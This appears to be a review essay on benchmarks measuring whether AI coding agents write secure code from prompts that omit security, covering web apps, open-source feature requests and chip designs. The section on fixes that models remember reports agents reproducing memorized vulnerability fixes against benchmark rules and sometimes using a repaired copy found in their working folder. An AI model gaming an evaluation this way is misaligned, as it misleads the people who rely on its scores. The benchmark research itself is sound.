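| Oracle reminder | 317 | 269 | 48 | 85% |

The secure shares are close to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were 61%, 76% and 86%. The newer model wrote far more programs that worked, but without a reminder, a working program was hardly more likely to be secure. The comparison is rough because the older figures leave out 41 tasks, and the tasks that only the newer model could solve may be harder to secure. Still, these figures give little reason to expect that a model will infer more about security just because it programs better.

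The tradeoff from adding a reminder did improve. With the generic reminder, Opus 4.5 produced six fewer working programs and 39 more secure ones. With its reminder, Sonnet had lost far more working programs than it gained in secure ones.

The generic reminder also achieved 39 of the oracle's 49 additional secure programs. So in most of the cases where a reminder helped, Opus 4.5 seems to have needed only to be told that security mattered, and could then work out the attacks itself. This BaxBench result comes from a single model, however.

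Exploits succeeded against 48 programs even though the prompt had named the weakness. These look more like capability failures, because the prompt left nothing to infer about the tested weaknesses, except perhaps how strict the protection had to be.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation, showed a similar pattern. In von Arx and colleagues' main runs, which appear to have used the prompt with no security reminder, 81% of its programs were correct and 60% were both correct and secure. With the generic reminder, 80% were correct and 70% were both correct and secure. These rates aren't comparable with the leaderboard's because the team corrected some faulty functional tests and left out uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400).

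They also tried coding agents, using Claude Code for Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex for GPT-5. The agents' prompt asked them to write their own tests for correctness and security. The comparison is with a single answer to the generic reminder:

| Model and setting | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, single answer | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| Sonnet 4.5, agent | 81% | 54% | 67% |
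| GPT-5, single answer | 57% | 52% | 91% |
| GPT-5, agent | 74% | 59% | 80% |

GPT-5 produced many more working programs as an agent, but fewer than half of the additional ones were secure. Sonnet 4.5's programs became markedly less secure. Working as an agent may have led the models to focus on getting the program to run, or the sentence about writing tests may be a weaker reminder than the one about best practices. The results can't separate these explanations because the agent setting and the reminder changed at the same time.

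The only results for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, come from small runs by Farinha, in which Claude Code implemented each of the 28 scenarios once in each of two Python frameworks. With the oracle reminder, the number of correct and secure programs rose from 16 to 20 in FastAPI but fell from 18 to 15 in Flask, because six fewer Flask programs worked. With so few programs, either difference could be due to chance.

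### Attacks nobody tried, and good code that failed

The new tests by von Arx and colleagues flagged more than twice as many insecure programs as the original tests did on the same code. Sonnet 4.5's correct-and-secure rate fell from 60% to 44%. The new tests covered more variants of the original attacks in 11 scenarios and additional types of weakness in six. The team checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound, so most of the additional failures are probably real vulnerabilities that the original exploits missed.

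The new tests also missed some flaws. Of 2,227 working programs, they passed 164 that had failed the experts' tests, mostly because GPT-5, the language model that wrote the new tests, didn't explicitly check for passwords stored as plain text. The registration-form studies had measured that flaw for years.

The resource tests have a different problem. In both sets, von Arx and colleagues found that tests meant to exhaust the server were often spurious, because they depended on how much traffic the application should handle, which wasn't specified. For example, a limit of one megabyte per message would be sensible for one forum but unreasonable for another. A failed test may therefore show only that the code was written for different users than the tester expected.

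BaxBench covers just 13 types of weakness, so the oracle reminder can make a model look more careful than it is. Opus 4.5 wrote programs for 28 scenarios, and Farinha searched them for protections that no test checks. With or without the oracle reminder, none of the programs limited how fast a visitor could send requests or locked an account after repeated failed logins. The reminder did have some wider effect, since nine of the 28 programs written with it limited the length of input fields, compared with none from the silent prompt. Other additions to the prompt don't depend on knowing the tests. In the same small experiment, written requirements brought the secure share to the oracle reminder's level, and *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that naming likely risks improves security on BaxBench, with a modest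 drop in working code.

Some programs fail the functional tests because they reject the values the tests use. These include five-character passwords such as "pass1", an 11-character application secret, and card numbers that fail the standard check for typing errors. An application that requires eight-character passwords rejects the test users and counts as broken, although the request never said that short passwords must work. Reminders make such strictness more likely, so the tests account for part of the apparent drop in working programs. When Farinha scored the Opus 4.7 programs again with more realistic values and the latest version of the tests, the oracle's total in Flask rose from 15 to 18, while the silent prompt's rose only from 18 to 19. The larger rise for the oracle fits this explanation, but the evidence is weaker because Farinha chose these changes after seeing the first results.

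Other failures came from plain mistakes in the benchmark. An image converter had to show each frame of an animation for a specified time, but the test read milliseconds as seconds. As a result, the test rejected nearly every correct program and accepted a few wrong ones. Von Arx and colleagues corrected the test for their own runs and told the BaxBench team. Farinha found two scenarios in which the security tests always end without a result, so no program can be judged secure in them.

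The tasks have also been public since early 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Vero and colleagues never released model answers, but the tests and exploits are public, and a model that had seen them would know which attacks to expect even without a security reminder. von Arx and colleagues' 40 new scenarios allow a rough check. On the 20 designed to be about as complex as the originals, Sonnet 4.5 had a correct-and-secure rate of 40%, compared with 60% on BaxBench. Most of that gap is probably due to the stricter exploits, which alone lowered the BaxBench figure to 44%. The share of working programs was slightly higher on the new tasks, at 84% compared with 81%. Prior exposure to the benchmark therefore doesn't seem to explain much of Sonnet 4.5's score, although any model trained later would need the same check.

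## Feature requests in existing software projects

BaxBench asks for new applications, so the model must guess who might attack from the request alone. Programmers more often add features to existing projects, where the code contains evidence about the project's users and defences. A model that reads neighbouring files may find a permission check, or a function that other parts of the program use to clean up file names. Benchmarks built from real projects test whether models use this evidence.

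### Turning an old vulnerability into a feature request

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from security fixes in open-source Python projects. They made each task in four steps:

1. They took a change that had fixed a known vulnerability and went back to the version just before it, which worked but had the flaw.
2. A coding agent deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw.
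3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary bug report. It worked from the vulnerable code, so it couldn't give away the fix, and it had instructions not to mention security.
4. A third agent compared the request with the repaired code. If the repair contained anything that the request didn't call for, even by reasonable inference, the process started again with a larger deletion.

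The agent under test receives the request and the project without the feature. Its code must pass the project's functional tests and the security tests that the developers added when they fixed the vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. The projects average 162,000 lines of code, and rebuilding a feature takes about 175 lines.

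The fourth step is meant to ensure that a careful reader could infer the protection from the request and the project. But the language model that made this judgment could see the repaired code, and a protection is much easier to justify in hindsight.

Human developers' first version of every feature in SusVibes was insecure, so their original code would score zero on the security tests. The benchmark's percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often everyday features are insecure, but they are more useful for comparing models and prompts.

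### A login that answers too quickly

One task comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent has to write `verify_password`, which checks a typed password against the stored hash. Some accounts have no usable password, such as those whose owners log in through their employer's system. For these accounts, the obvious solution is to return "no match" immediately, since no password can be right. Claude 4 Sonnet did this in SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and its code passed the functional tests.

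Password hashing is slow by design. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django hashes the password anyway, so that the refusal takes about as long as it would for a real user. If the code returns early when an account has no usable password, Django refuses that login noticeably faster than one with an invented username, and an attacker who times the replies can tell that the account exists. The secure version hashes the password every time, even when the login is certain to fail.

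To infer this, a model would have to read the login code that calls the function, notice that Django does apparently pointless work for unknown users, and conclude that its developers worry about attackers who measure response times. Django's developers don't know which sites will use their code, so it makes sense for them to protect the more sensitive ones, even though many website owners wouldn't care and some sites reveal on their sign-up page whether a username is taken.

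Other tasks require less imagination. In a library that keeps visitors logged in, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that read a session's creation time and maximum age but never compared them, so a stolen cookie would still work months later. An unenforced maximum age is arguably a functional bug, but SusVibes counts it as a security failure because the original developers classified the fix as a security fix.

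### Results with a reminder already in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues ended every request in their main experiments with a generic reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". In the first version of the paper, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced correct code on 122 of the 200 tasks (61.0%), and 21 of those solutions (10.5% of all tasks) were also secure. Across nine combinations of three models and three agents, the share of tasks with code that was both correct and secure ranged from 4.5% to 12.5%. There was no prompt without the reminder for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the reminder helped.

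A newer model didn't necessarily do better on security. In Claude Code, 34.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were correct, compared with 15.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but 4.5% of each model's solutions were both correct and secure.

Developers had written the security tests to check one particular fix, so the tests could reject a different fix that was equally sound. For the newest version of the paper, five software engineering experts reviewed the tests and found that 6.5% were tied to the original fix and another 44.0% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained.

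The recheck changed the results for the other two prompts, which added self-identified risks or the oracle reminder to the generic one.

| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | Correct, 200 tasks | Correct and secure, 200 tasks | Correct, 186 tasks | Correct and secure, 186 tasks | Secure share among correct, 186 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 61.0% | 10.5% | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
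| Self-identified risks | 52.5% | 9.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Oracle reminder | 56.0% | 10.5% | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

On the original tests, the extra help made no overall difference. Some vulnerable solutions became secure, but others that had worked, including some secure ones, stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that agents concentrated on security and neglected functional details. In one task, the agent succeeded in 81 steps with the generic reminder. With more security instructions, it spent four steps on security tests and 72 on the feature, and failed. This is weak evidence, since an agent can easily succeed on one run and fail on the next by chance.

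On the revised tests, the number of correct and secure solutions rises from 22 without hints to 27 with self-identified risks and 28 with the oracle reminder. A gain of five or six solutions could still be chance, but the claim that hints don't help at all no longer looks right. The gain from the oracle reminder is still smaller than Claude Opus 4.5's on BaxBench, though the models and tasks differ.

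### Naming a weakness and writing it anyway

When the agent identified the risks itself, it chose an average of 7.5 weaknesses per task, while the tests checked about one. Even so, it often missed the right one. Recall, the proportion of the true weaknesses that were among its choices, was 0.74 for secure solutions, 0.61 for those that worked but were vulnerable, and 0.60 for those that didn't work.

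Since nearly every task has a single true weakness, the 0.61 means that in about six out of ten vulnerable solutions, the agent named the right weakness and then left it in the code. One likely reason is that catalogue entries are very general. An agent that has listed "observable timing discrepancy" along with six irrelevant weaknesses still has to work out that an early return in a password function creates such a discrepancy.

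Tasks that involve several files were also much harder. On the revised benchmark, Claude 4 Sonnet with the generic reminder produced correct and secure solutions for 15.4% of the 130 tasks whose reference solution changes one file, but for only 3.0% of the 33 tasks whose reference solution changes more than two. Most of this gap comes from functional correctness, since the share of solutions that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 66.9% to 30.3%.

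### Commercial agents on the same tasks

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, has run SusVibes on commercial coding agents since February 2026. It instructs the agents to follow security best practices, as the original study did. The company has a commercial interest in low scores, and its leaderboard page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, advertises a product for making coding agents safer. But it has also published its scoring errors, and some of the corrections raised models' scores.

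| Tested in 2026 | Agent and model | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| March | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| April | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
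| November | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The September figures come from Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, and the November figures from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.1 first appeared with a correct-and-secure rate of 37.4%, which is one task more than the later figure of 36.9%.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both ran in Cursor and solved the same share of tasks, but GPT-5.5's solutions were secure more than twice as often, so programming ability can't explain the difference. On BaxBench, the secure share barely changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, whereas here it has roughly tripled since February. Models seem to have become better at working out which protections a project needs, at least when a prompt mentions security.

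Most working solutions from the best agents were still vulnerable in September. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that 67 of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that passed the functional tests were secure under the earlier score. A developer who checks only whether the tests pass can't tell the 67 secure solutions from the other 89.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026), a separate study funded by the security vendor Checkmarx, also found a large gap. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were also free of the flaw that the task was designed to test.

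Results also depend on the program that runs the model. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 in Cursor was correct on 72.6% of tasks and both correct and secure on 29%. In Claude Code, the figures were 60.3% and 19.6%, partly because the model often ran out of time.

One of Fable 5.1's successes is close to what SusVibes is meant to measure. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from Home Assistant, a program that controls lights, locks and other home devices. The agent had to make the error log available at a web address. The original developers had served it as a plain file, which anyone on the network could read without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the project's login and file-serving code, noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check", and wrote a page that required a login. Nobody had told it that the log was sensitive, but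 the project's code showed that other pages had a login check that a plain file would skip.

### Details that nobody could guess

Some security tests check a detail that a developer would almost never arrive at independently. Failing such a test reveals little about what a model infers, since even a model that identified the right attacker would probably fail it. Endor Labs excludes tasks with such tests from the scores. The published percentages for Fable 5.1 are based on 179 of the 200 tasks the agent attempted.

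The agents still attempt the excluded tasks, which can help reveal whether an agent has seen the answer before. If an agent produces the detail that could not be guessed, Compagna examines the run more closely.

The scoring program also made mistakes. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task from the image library Pillow in which the program counted a solution as secure even though the solution failed the one security test that mattered. The program compared the number of failed tests with an allowance for known faults but didn't check which tests had failed.

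### Fixes that models remember

The fixed versions of these projects are public, and many have been for years, so a model may reproduce a fix from its training data. Endor Labs forbids agents to recover an existing fix and removes any solution where it finds that they did. A program flags suspicious solutions, and a language model decides whether each one recovered the fix.

By June 2026, this process had confirmed 182 cases, and Compagna attributes 137 of them to memory. In six others, the agent had found a repaired copy of the code in its working folder. The clearest signs of memory were long comments that matched the original fix word for word and official vulnerability numbers that the request hadn't mentioned. In a task about uploaded files, a model reproduced the original developers' comment about which file types a browser may display "for security reasons".

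The correction can change which model comes out on top:

| Correct-and-secure rate in Claude Code | Remembered fixes kept | Remembered fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

A memorized fix works as well as any other for someone maintaining one of these projects. But it won't help with a new feature that nobody has repaired yet, and it is poor evidence that the model inferred anything about attackers. The correction can underestimate inference because it counts every removed solution as a failure, even if the model could have found the protection without memorization. It can also overestimate inference because it misses solutions that reuse the idea behind a memorized fix but are written differently.

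The correction also makes Fable 5.2's scores hard to interpret. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, compared with 17 of Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2's count of correct solutions fell by about 40, so the removals could account for the whole drop. Its secure share of 57% comes from a smaller and different set of tasks, so it may not reflect any improvement.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that the gains in 2026 are real. Its correct-and-secure rate was 34.1%, up from 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model tested in the same agent. Compagna checked 16 suspicious solutions and confirmed none as cheating.

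### How neighbouring code changes the answer

SusVibes gives the agent the whole project and lets it decide what to read. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead controls what the model sees. It has 145 tasks made from 144 recorded vulnerabilities in 51 projects, covering seven programming languages. The model receives a file with some code missing, a description of what the missing code should do, and selected code from elsewhere in the project. The description doesn't mention any attack or defence. Each answer has to pass functional tests and then withstand a working exploit.

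Yu and colleagues kept the task and the prompt fixed and varied the context selected for the model. They tested six models on 145 tasks under 19 conditions, three times each, for a total of 49,590 answers. Two experts had judged where a model could find the security rule that each task required. In 38 tasks, the rule followed from the description and the file with the gap. In 99, the model also needed code from elsewhere in the project, and in the remaining eight even that code wasn't enough. A model that saw only the file with the gap therefore lacked the evidence it needed in about three quarters of the tasks.

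In an example from libjpeg-turbo, an image library, the missing code reads the width and height of a GIF image. A malicious file can give a width of zero, which makes the program divide by zero. The library's code for other image formats already rejects such files. With four selections of the library's code that lacked such a check, GPT-5.4 wrote working but vulnerable code in every run. When the selection included the check from another format, the model copied it, and its code was secure in every run.

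| What the model saw, average of six models | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the file with the gap | 56.9% | 12.6% | 22% |
| The same, with a generic security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 25% |
| As much of the project as fits in a very long prompt | 60.9% | 12.1% | 20% |
| Code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 26% |
| Code on the path from untrusted input to a sensitive operation, with its checks | 61.2% | 18.1% | 30% |
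| The relevant protections and attack path, chosen by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 40% |

The generic reminder raised the correct-and-secure rate by only 1.3 percentage points, far less than it did for Opus 4.5 on BaxBench. The models differ, but the difference in tasks probably explains more of the gap. A model can infer from its general training that a forum should neutralise code in visitors' posts, but neither that training nor a reminder about security specifies which permission a particular project requires.

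More code didn't help by itself either. The very long prompts, which contained an average of 118,000 tokens (word fragments) from the project, produced slightly fewer secure answers than the single file did. Eleven of the selection methods had been designed to help models write working code. The most effective of these raised the share of correct answers by 8.2 percentage points, but none raised the share of answers that were both correct and secure by more than 3.7 points, and none of those gains was statistically significant.

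### Protections taken out and bad examples put in

Yu and colleagues also edited the selections directly, using three of the models. Starting from the experts' selection, they removed one kind of protection at a time, such as a safe function or a permission rule. The correct-and-secure rate fell by 3.9 to 8.1 points. Replacing the protections with irrelevant code of the same length led to nearly the same losses, so the models had been using the content of the protections. Merely giving a protection a neutral name lowered the rate by 3.1 points, which suggests that models recognise a protection partly by a name like `check_permission`.

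Vulnerable examples had the opposite effect. In 74 tasks, the project contained similar code in which the same vulnerability had not been fixed. When Yu and colleagues inserted one such example, the share of working but exploitable answers rose by 6.3 points, even though the selection still included the protection. Irrelevant code of the same length raised the share by only 0.6 points.

It's understandable that a model copies similar code that lacks protection. If every similar page in a project skips a check, a new employee might also conclude that the check was left out on purpose. In these cases, though, the existing code was unprotected because nobody had noticed the flaw, and a model can't easily tell an oversight from a decision.

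A task from OpenEMR, which manages medical records, shows how specific the missing rule can be. The code lets staff amend a patient's record, but a flaw allowed any logged-in user to do so. The right permission appeared only in another file, and similar pages had no check. When the models saw only the file they had to complete, none of their 18 answers was secure. When they were given general security advice, one of 18 was secure. Some of the other answers required only a login, which a malicious staff member would already have, while others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who were supposed to use the page. When the models saw the material experts had selected, 12 of 18 answers were secure.

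### What agents look for

A coding agent can search the whole project, so in principle it can find the rule. Yu and colleagues tested SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The agents came across the relevant protection in only 27% to 36% of runs. When the project contained a bad example, they came across one in 43% to 51% of runs. About 71% of their searches included something functional, such as a file format, and 9% included a security concept. The agents' correct-and-secure rates, between 16.1% and 18.4%, were close to those the same models achieved from a single prompt with a good selection of code.

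The code was correct and secure in 34.5% of runs where the agent saw the protection and used it, compared with 12.7% of runs where the agent never saw it. This comparison is observational, and agents may find protections more often on easier tasks. In 41% of the runs where the agent saw the protection, the agent didn't use it, and only 15.8% of those runs produced correct and secure code.

The single-prompt experiments show a similar problem. When the context in the prompt was selected for function, 20.6 of every 100 answers worked but were exploitable, and their prompts lacked the necessary protection. Selecting the context for security cut that to 12.3. But exploitable answers in which the model ignored or misused a protection it had been shown rose from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100. Misuse looks like a capability failure. In the OpenEMR task, for example, some answers checked the right permission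 only after the program had processed the change. An ignored protection is harder to classify, because the model may have been able to use it but not realised that it applied.

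## Hardware designs whose security duties are written in another document

Chip designers write code in hardware description languages such as Verilog and VHDL. The code describes a circuit's registers, which each store a few bits, and how their contents change with each tick of a clock. Design tools turn the code into a layout that a factory can manufacture.

Nobody can change a chip's circuit after it is manufactured, so a missing permission check can't be fixed with an update as it could on a website. It needs a software workaround, if one exists, or a replacement chip. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes a recent attack that combines a flaw in the chips' USB hardware with a mistake in the BootROM, the first code that runs when an iPhone starts. BootROM code is permanent, so an operating system update can't fully correct the problem,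 though an attacker needs physical access to the phone.

In the A.S.E 2.0 tasks, the missing rule was usually elsewhere in the project's code. Hardware projects may keep such rules in a separate security document, or may not write them down.

### A circuit that should forget

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, give a formal definition of a request that leaves security out. Let O_w be the set of duties that a design must fulfil to be free of a weakness w. A specification s is security-incomplete with respect to w if at least one of those duties doesn't follow from what s states:

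Incomplete(s, w) ⇔ there is a duty o in O_w such that content(s) ⊬ o

Their example is a circuit that handles secrets, such as one that encrypts messages. It receives a key and a message, computes the result and signals that it has finished. The key stays in its register until something overwrites it, so the next program to use the circuit may be able to read it. The catalogue lists this weakness as CWE-226, sensitive information not removed before reuse. To be free of it, the circuit has at least three duties:

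1. It must overwrite everything that held a secret before the operation completes.
2. It must do this after an error or an abort as well as after a success.
3. Its outputs must not expose leftover values between completion and the next write.

The second duty is easy to miss, as this invented fragment of Verilog shows:

```
DONE:   begin  key <= 0;  state <= IDLE;  end
ABORT:  begin             state <= IDLE;  end
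```

The circuit erases the key and goes idle after a successful run, but it goes idle without erasing the key after an abort. An attacker can therefore keep the key in place by getting an operation cancelled halfway through. An ordinary test only checks that a known message encrypts correctly, so the fragment would pass, as would a version that never erased the key.

The definition doesn't depend on whether the specification mentions security. A specification that requires a buffer to read as zero after completion implies the first duty, even though the requirement looks purely functional. The benchmark prompt that required a bounds check by describing a return value was complete in the same sense, at least for that check.

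However, the definition always depends on which weakness somebody has chosen. Almost any functional description is incomplete with respect to some weakness, and the definition doesn't determine whether the chip's owner needs protection from it. Yang and colleagues derived the duties from the catalogue's mitigation advice, which they note is not exhaustive.

### Where OpenTitan lists its protections

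To show that real projects separate function from security, Yang and colleagues examined OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip. OpenTitan's *Comportability Definition and Specification* describes how each block, or reusable part of the chip, can list its security countermeasures in a machine-readable configuration file. Of the 31 blocks with such a file, 28 list countermeasures there, 283 in total. A model given only the functional description may therefore lack this information.

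The count doesn't show that the functional descriptions omit the countermeasures, because a countermeasure can appear in both places. For example, OpenTitan's list for its AES encryption block includes "Key registers are cleared with pseudo-random data", and the security hardening section of the block's *Theory of Operation* also describes the clearing. There is good evidence that OpenTitan keeps a separate, complete record of the security duties, but weaker evidence that a designer who read the whole description would miss them. The other three projects that Yang and colleagues drew on keep no such record, so their designers had to find the duties in other ways.

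The AES block also shows how much a security duty depends on the attacker and the intended use. Overwriting an old key with zeros would stop someone from reading it through the circuit's outputs. But when a register changes from a key to all zeros, the number of bits that flip equals the number of ones in the key, and someone who measures the chip's power consumption may be able to use that to learn about the key. OpenTitan therefore suggests overwriting sensitive registers with random values.

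The block clears its internal working state in the last round of every encryption, but it clears the key registers only on reset or on a software command. A processor can thus load a key once and encrypt a long message with it. A model that interpreted "before the operation completes" as before the end of each 16-byte piece of the message would break this feature, so someone who knows how the chip will be used has to define completion.

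### Ninety-eight designs and three prompts

Yang and colleagues built the SecRTL-Gen benchmark from 98 parts of real open-source chip designs. Each part comes in four languages (Verilog, SystemVerilog, VHDL and a Python library for hardware), which makes 392 tasks. The designs cover five families of weakness, all involving who can reach which data or settings. Examples include leftover secrets, registers that accept commands from unprivileged software, and protected memory regions that overlap.

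The researchers give the model a functional specification that deliberately omits the security duties. The model's design then runs in a simulator, where one set of tests checks its function and another runs attacks, such as reading a buffer after the work is done. The tests use only the circuit's inputs and outputs. Three engineers reviewed every case to confirm that the specification was clear, the reference design was secure and the tests were sound. The benchmark does not cover attacks that measure power or induce faults, although many of OpenTitan's 283 countermeasures defend against them.

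The first of the three prompts is a silent prompt. The second asks the model to write its own security analysis of the specification before writing the design. This resembles the self-identified risks in SusVibes, except that the model has no list to choose from. The third also asks for an analysis, but it includes the name and catalogue description of the weakness that the tests will check. It is therefore an oracle reminder, though the model still has to work out which registers the weakness concerns.

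Five models attempted each task five times with each prompt. Their average security pass rates ranged from 14.5% to 35.4% with the silent prompt, from 48.0% to 57.8% with their own analysis, and from 55.8% to 63.5% with the weakness named. These rates include designs that passed the security tests but didn't work. The averages across all five models were:

| Prompt | Functional tests passed | Security tests passed | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share among correct |
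|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 25% |
| Own security analysis first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% | 72% |
| Weakness named | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% | 84% |

Both security prompts led to considerably fewer working designs, as reminders did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BaxBench, but here the correct-and-secure rate still more than doubled. Of every 100 designs, those that worked but were insecure fell from 57 with the silent prompt to 18 with the model's own analysis and 10 when the prompt named the weakness. Those that failed both sets of tests rose from 19 to 28 and then 31. For a chip this is probably a good trade, because ordinary simulation will expose a broken design before anyone pays to manufacture it.

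### Whether the models knew about the weakness

Yang and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is a lack of "weakness awareness", because security improved so much when the prompt named the weakness. But the model's own analysis, with no outside information about weaknesses, produced 31 of the 36 points of improvement, and the name itself added only about five. The models must already have contained information about most of these weaknesses in some form. The silent prompt gave them no reason to use it, so most of the gap looks like specification failure.

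DeepSeek v4 Pro had the lowest security rate with the silent prompt, at 14.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest, at 35.4%. After the models wrote their own analyses, their rates were 57.0% and 54.2%, respectively. These results also suggest that the silent prompt measured mainly what each model assumes by default, rather than how well it can defend a circuit when it tries.

Lack of awareness doesn't explain all of the remaining failures. With the weakness named, the models passed the security tests on an average of 67% of the SystemVerilog tasks but only 48% of the VHDL tasks. The designs and named weaknesses were the same in both languages, so the difference must come from writing the code, or perhaps from the tools that run it. Functional pass rates were also much lower in VHDL, and a design that doesn't compile fails both kinds of test.

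The analysis prompt both raises the subject of security and gives the model room to reason before it answers, and the experiment also can't separate these two effects. The room to reason may have helped unusually much because Yang and colleagues ran all five models with thinking switched off, so with the silent prompt the models had to start on the design with no intermediate reasoning. A model that thinks by default might notice some of the duties by itself, which would improve the silent prompt's results and reduce the benefit of the analysis prompt.

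*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) did include reasoning models. Its 924 tasks are in Verilog and in C for firmware, the software closest to the hardware, and cover 76 types of weakness. Given only the functional requirements, GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting met 91.7% of them in a single attempt but only 40.0% of the hidden security requirements. OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model, met 35.6% of the security requirements, while Llama 4 Maverick, which has no separate reasoning step, met 35.9%. So reasoning alone doesn't seem to close the gap. These percentages count individual requirements, so they can't be compared directly with those from SecRTL-Gen, where a design has to pass every test.

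Chen and colleagues also tried a generic security reminder that didn't require an analysis. It noticeably improved the security of several closed models' designs, and naming the class of weakness improved it further. Smaller open models hardly improved even when the prompt named the class, which looks more like a capability failure. Without a reminder, security scores had no significant correlation with general coding ability, but with either kind of hint, models that were better at coding also wrote more secure designs. This fits the idea that prompts that don't mention security mostly expose specification failures.

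These scores warrant some caution because language models generated the HardSecBench specifications, reference designs and tests, and human experts audited only 100 randomly chosen tasks. All of the generating agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which also had the highest single-attempt security score, at 42.5%. It may be the best model, or it may be better at inferring requirements that it generated itself.

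### Repairing a design until it works

Engineers rarely accept the first draft of a circuit, so a fairer test might let the model fix its mistakes. In a second setting, Chen and colleagues had another model give feedback on functional faults for up to five rounds. Functional scores rose to between 93% and 98%, but security scores rose by only 4 to 12 points, to between 37% and 46%. Some of the security increase may have come from designs that had first failed the security tests because they didn't work.

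Yang and colleagues found no security benefit from MAGE, a system of agents that writes its own functional tests and repairs a design until it passes. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, MAGE produced correct and secure designs 7.9% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the silent prompt alone. Adding an agent that wrote security tests raised the rate to 24.2%, but the same model reached 45.0% when it only wrote a security analysis first. Each agent system ran only once, but the difference is large, and the version with security tests also used about 85,000 tokens per task. One possible explanation is that an agent has to think of an attack before it can test for it, so a duty it overlooks in the design can also be missing from the tests.

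Yang and colleagues' method, RTL-Obliger, tries to derive the duties from the functional specification. A language model first converts the specification into a graph of the circuit's registers, memories and operations. An ordinary program then compares the graph with patterns based on the weakness catalogue to find missing protections. For example, if a reusable register receives a secret and no step clears it, the program reports the register and the missing step. A language model then discards duties that don't apply, drafts the design from the functional specification alone and revises it to meet the remaining duties. Across the five models, the average correct-and-secure rate was 61.6%, compared with 49.6% and 51.4% for the researchers' versions of two earlier methods, SecV and RESCUE, which supply security knowledge during generation. RTL-Obliger's patterns and the knowledge given to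 the other two methods cover the same five families of weakness as the tests, so the scores don't measure how well any of the methods would handle an unanticipated weakness. RTL-Obliger failed to produce a correct and secure design in 3,765 of 9,800 attempts. In 73.2% of those failures, the model had received a list of duties for the design.

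## What the word "secure" changes in a model's reasoning and in its code

Many generic reminders amount to little more than the word "secure". A model could respond to the word by working out who might attack this particular program and how. It could also imitate the style of secure code by adding things that secure programs tend to contain, such as input checks and error messages. Either response could raise a benchmark score, but imitating a style won't help much when a program has an unusual risk.

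In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second response. They asked QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, for a function that greets a user by name on a website. Its code put the username straight into the page, which left the site open to cross-site scripting. When the prompt also asked for secure code, the model reasoned about security but changed the code only to strip spaces from the name.

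If the word "secure" mainly cues a style, adding it to a request should change the model's answer about as much for a small game as for a password manager.

### Two instructions for four small models

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) ran nearly that test on four code models small enough for a laptop, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models wrote C++ from 166 sections of eleven public requirements documents, including ones for a password manager, a police case system, a web store and a small game. For each section, the model planned up to five functions, then wrote a few short steps of reasoning for each function, followed by the code.

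The two prompts differed only in their opening. One began "Write C++ code." The other began "Write secure, robust, and defensive C++ code" and asked the model to follow best practices for validating input and for handling memory and resources safely.

The researchers searched the models' reasoning for phrases about validation, memory and resources, threats, and prevention. The share of steps with such a phrase rose from 7.1% with the plain prompt to 18.1% with the secure one. The share was still 16.2% after the researchers deleted wording copied from the prompt, so the models weren't just repeating the instruction.

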